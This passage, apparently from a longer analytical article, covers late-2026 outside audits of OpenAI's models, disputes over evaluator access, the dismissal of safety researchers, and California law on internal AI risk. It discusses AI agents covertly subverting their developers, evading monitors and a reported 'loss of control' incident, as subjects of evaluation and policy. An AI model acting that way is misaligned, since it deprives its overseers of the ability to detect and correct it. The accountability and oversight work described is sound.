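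Evaluators also need enough time. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack worked on site for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. Outsiders who visit for a few days therefore have too few people to read the material, as do the companies they inspect.

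Amodei had promised to let outsiders such as METR check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and how well its models were aligned. Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase, which it also linked to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it had signed in September. Mowshowitz and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the terms, which differ considerably:

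| Organisation | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
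| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and safety case documents for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and has a preliminary agreement for a broader study of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access.

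Apollo's task is the closest to what Pachocki's milestone would require. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive records of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may also remove the evidence behind a conclusion from the published report. Apollo can explain how much a redaction weakens its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.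 Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Many AI safety researchers say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others. In October, METR had said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

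Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a large omission, since the Hugging Face attack lasted as long as it did largely because OpenAI hadn't turned on monitors it already had. An evaluator who looks only at models could miss a failure like that.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. This concern justifies some limits, such as OpenAI's earlier rule that evaluators use the company's devices and leave them on the premises. It is a weaker reason for letting the company choose which employees an evaluator may question.

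By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

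If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo might still be able to say whether that training run encouraged subversion. It couldn't say whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that is in the records of employees' everyday work. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing but still informative, as long as nobody treated it as a pass. Under Pachocki's rule, an inconclusive assessment should mean that the developer hasn't met the milestone.

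### The October dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. In a letter, the researchers said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, as Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

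OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. In the same statement, it denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and agrees that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026).

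Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence. Either way, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may decide it's safer to tell an evaluator less. Clear written rules about what staff can share would reduce this problem.

### Accountability and the law

Keeping AI systems monitorable also helps courts decide who is responsible for harm, which often depends on what a company knew, what it could have foreseen and whether it took reasonable care. If nobody can find out why an agent acted as it did, the victim may be unable to show that the developer should have prevented the harm. A legislature could make developers pay whether or not they were careless, so that victims would get compensation without anyone having to explain the model. But the developer would still need an explanation to prevent a recurrence, and there might be no court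 to order payment after a loss of control.

A lawsuit in California may test some of this. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Important evidence could come from the agents' chains of thought, which may show what they were trying to do, and from OpenAI's internal messages, which may show who knew about it. If future models write down less of their reasoning, there will be less evidence of what they were trying to do.

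California also has one of the few laws that deal with internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They also have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these internal risks. Developers must report certain serious incidents, such as when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But the act doesn't require them to measure monitorability or publish a score for it, and it doesn't set a level below which they have to stop.

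Some AI researchers are sceptical of fixed red lines and prefer reporting and monitoring. Reporting has the advantage that nobody has to agree beforehand on which level of capability is dangerous, and Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know what the next level will bring. A law could require developers to report perplexity and monitorability for their strongest internal models every month, and have outside evaluators check a sample of the figures. In a fast takeoff, though, a monthly report might describe a model the developer had already replaced. Somebody would also need the authority to stop development as soon as the figures looked bad.
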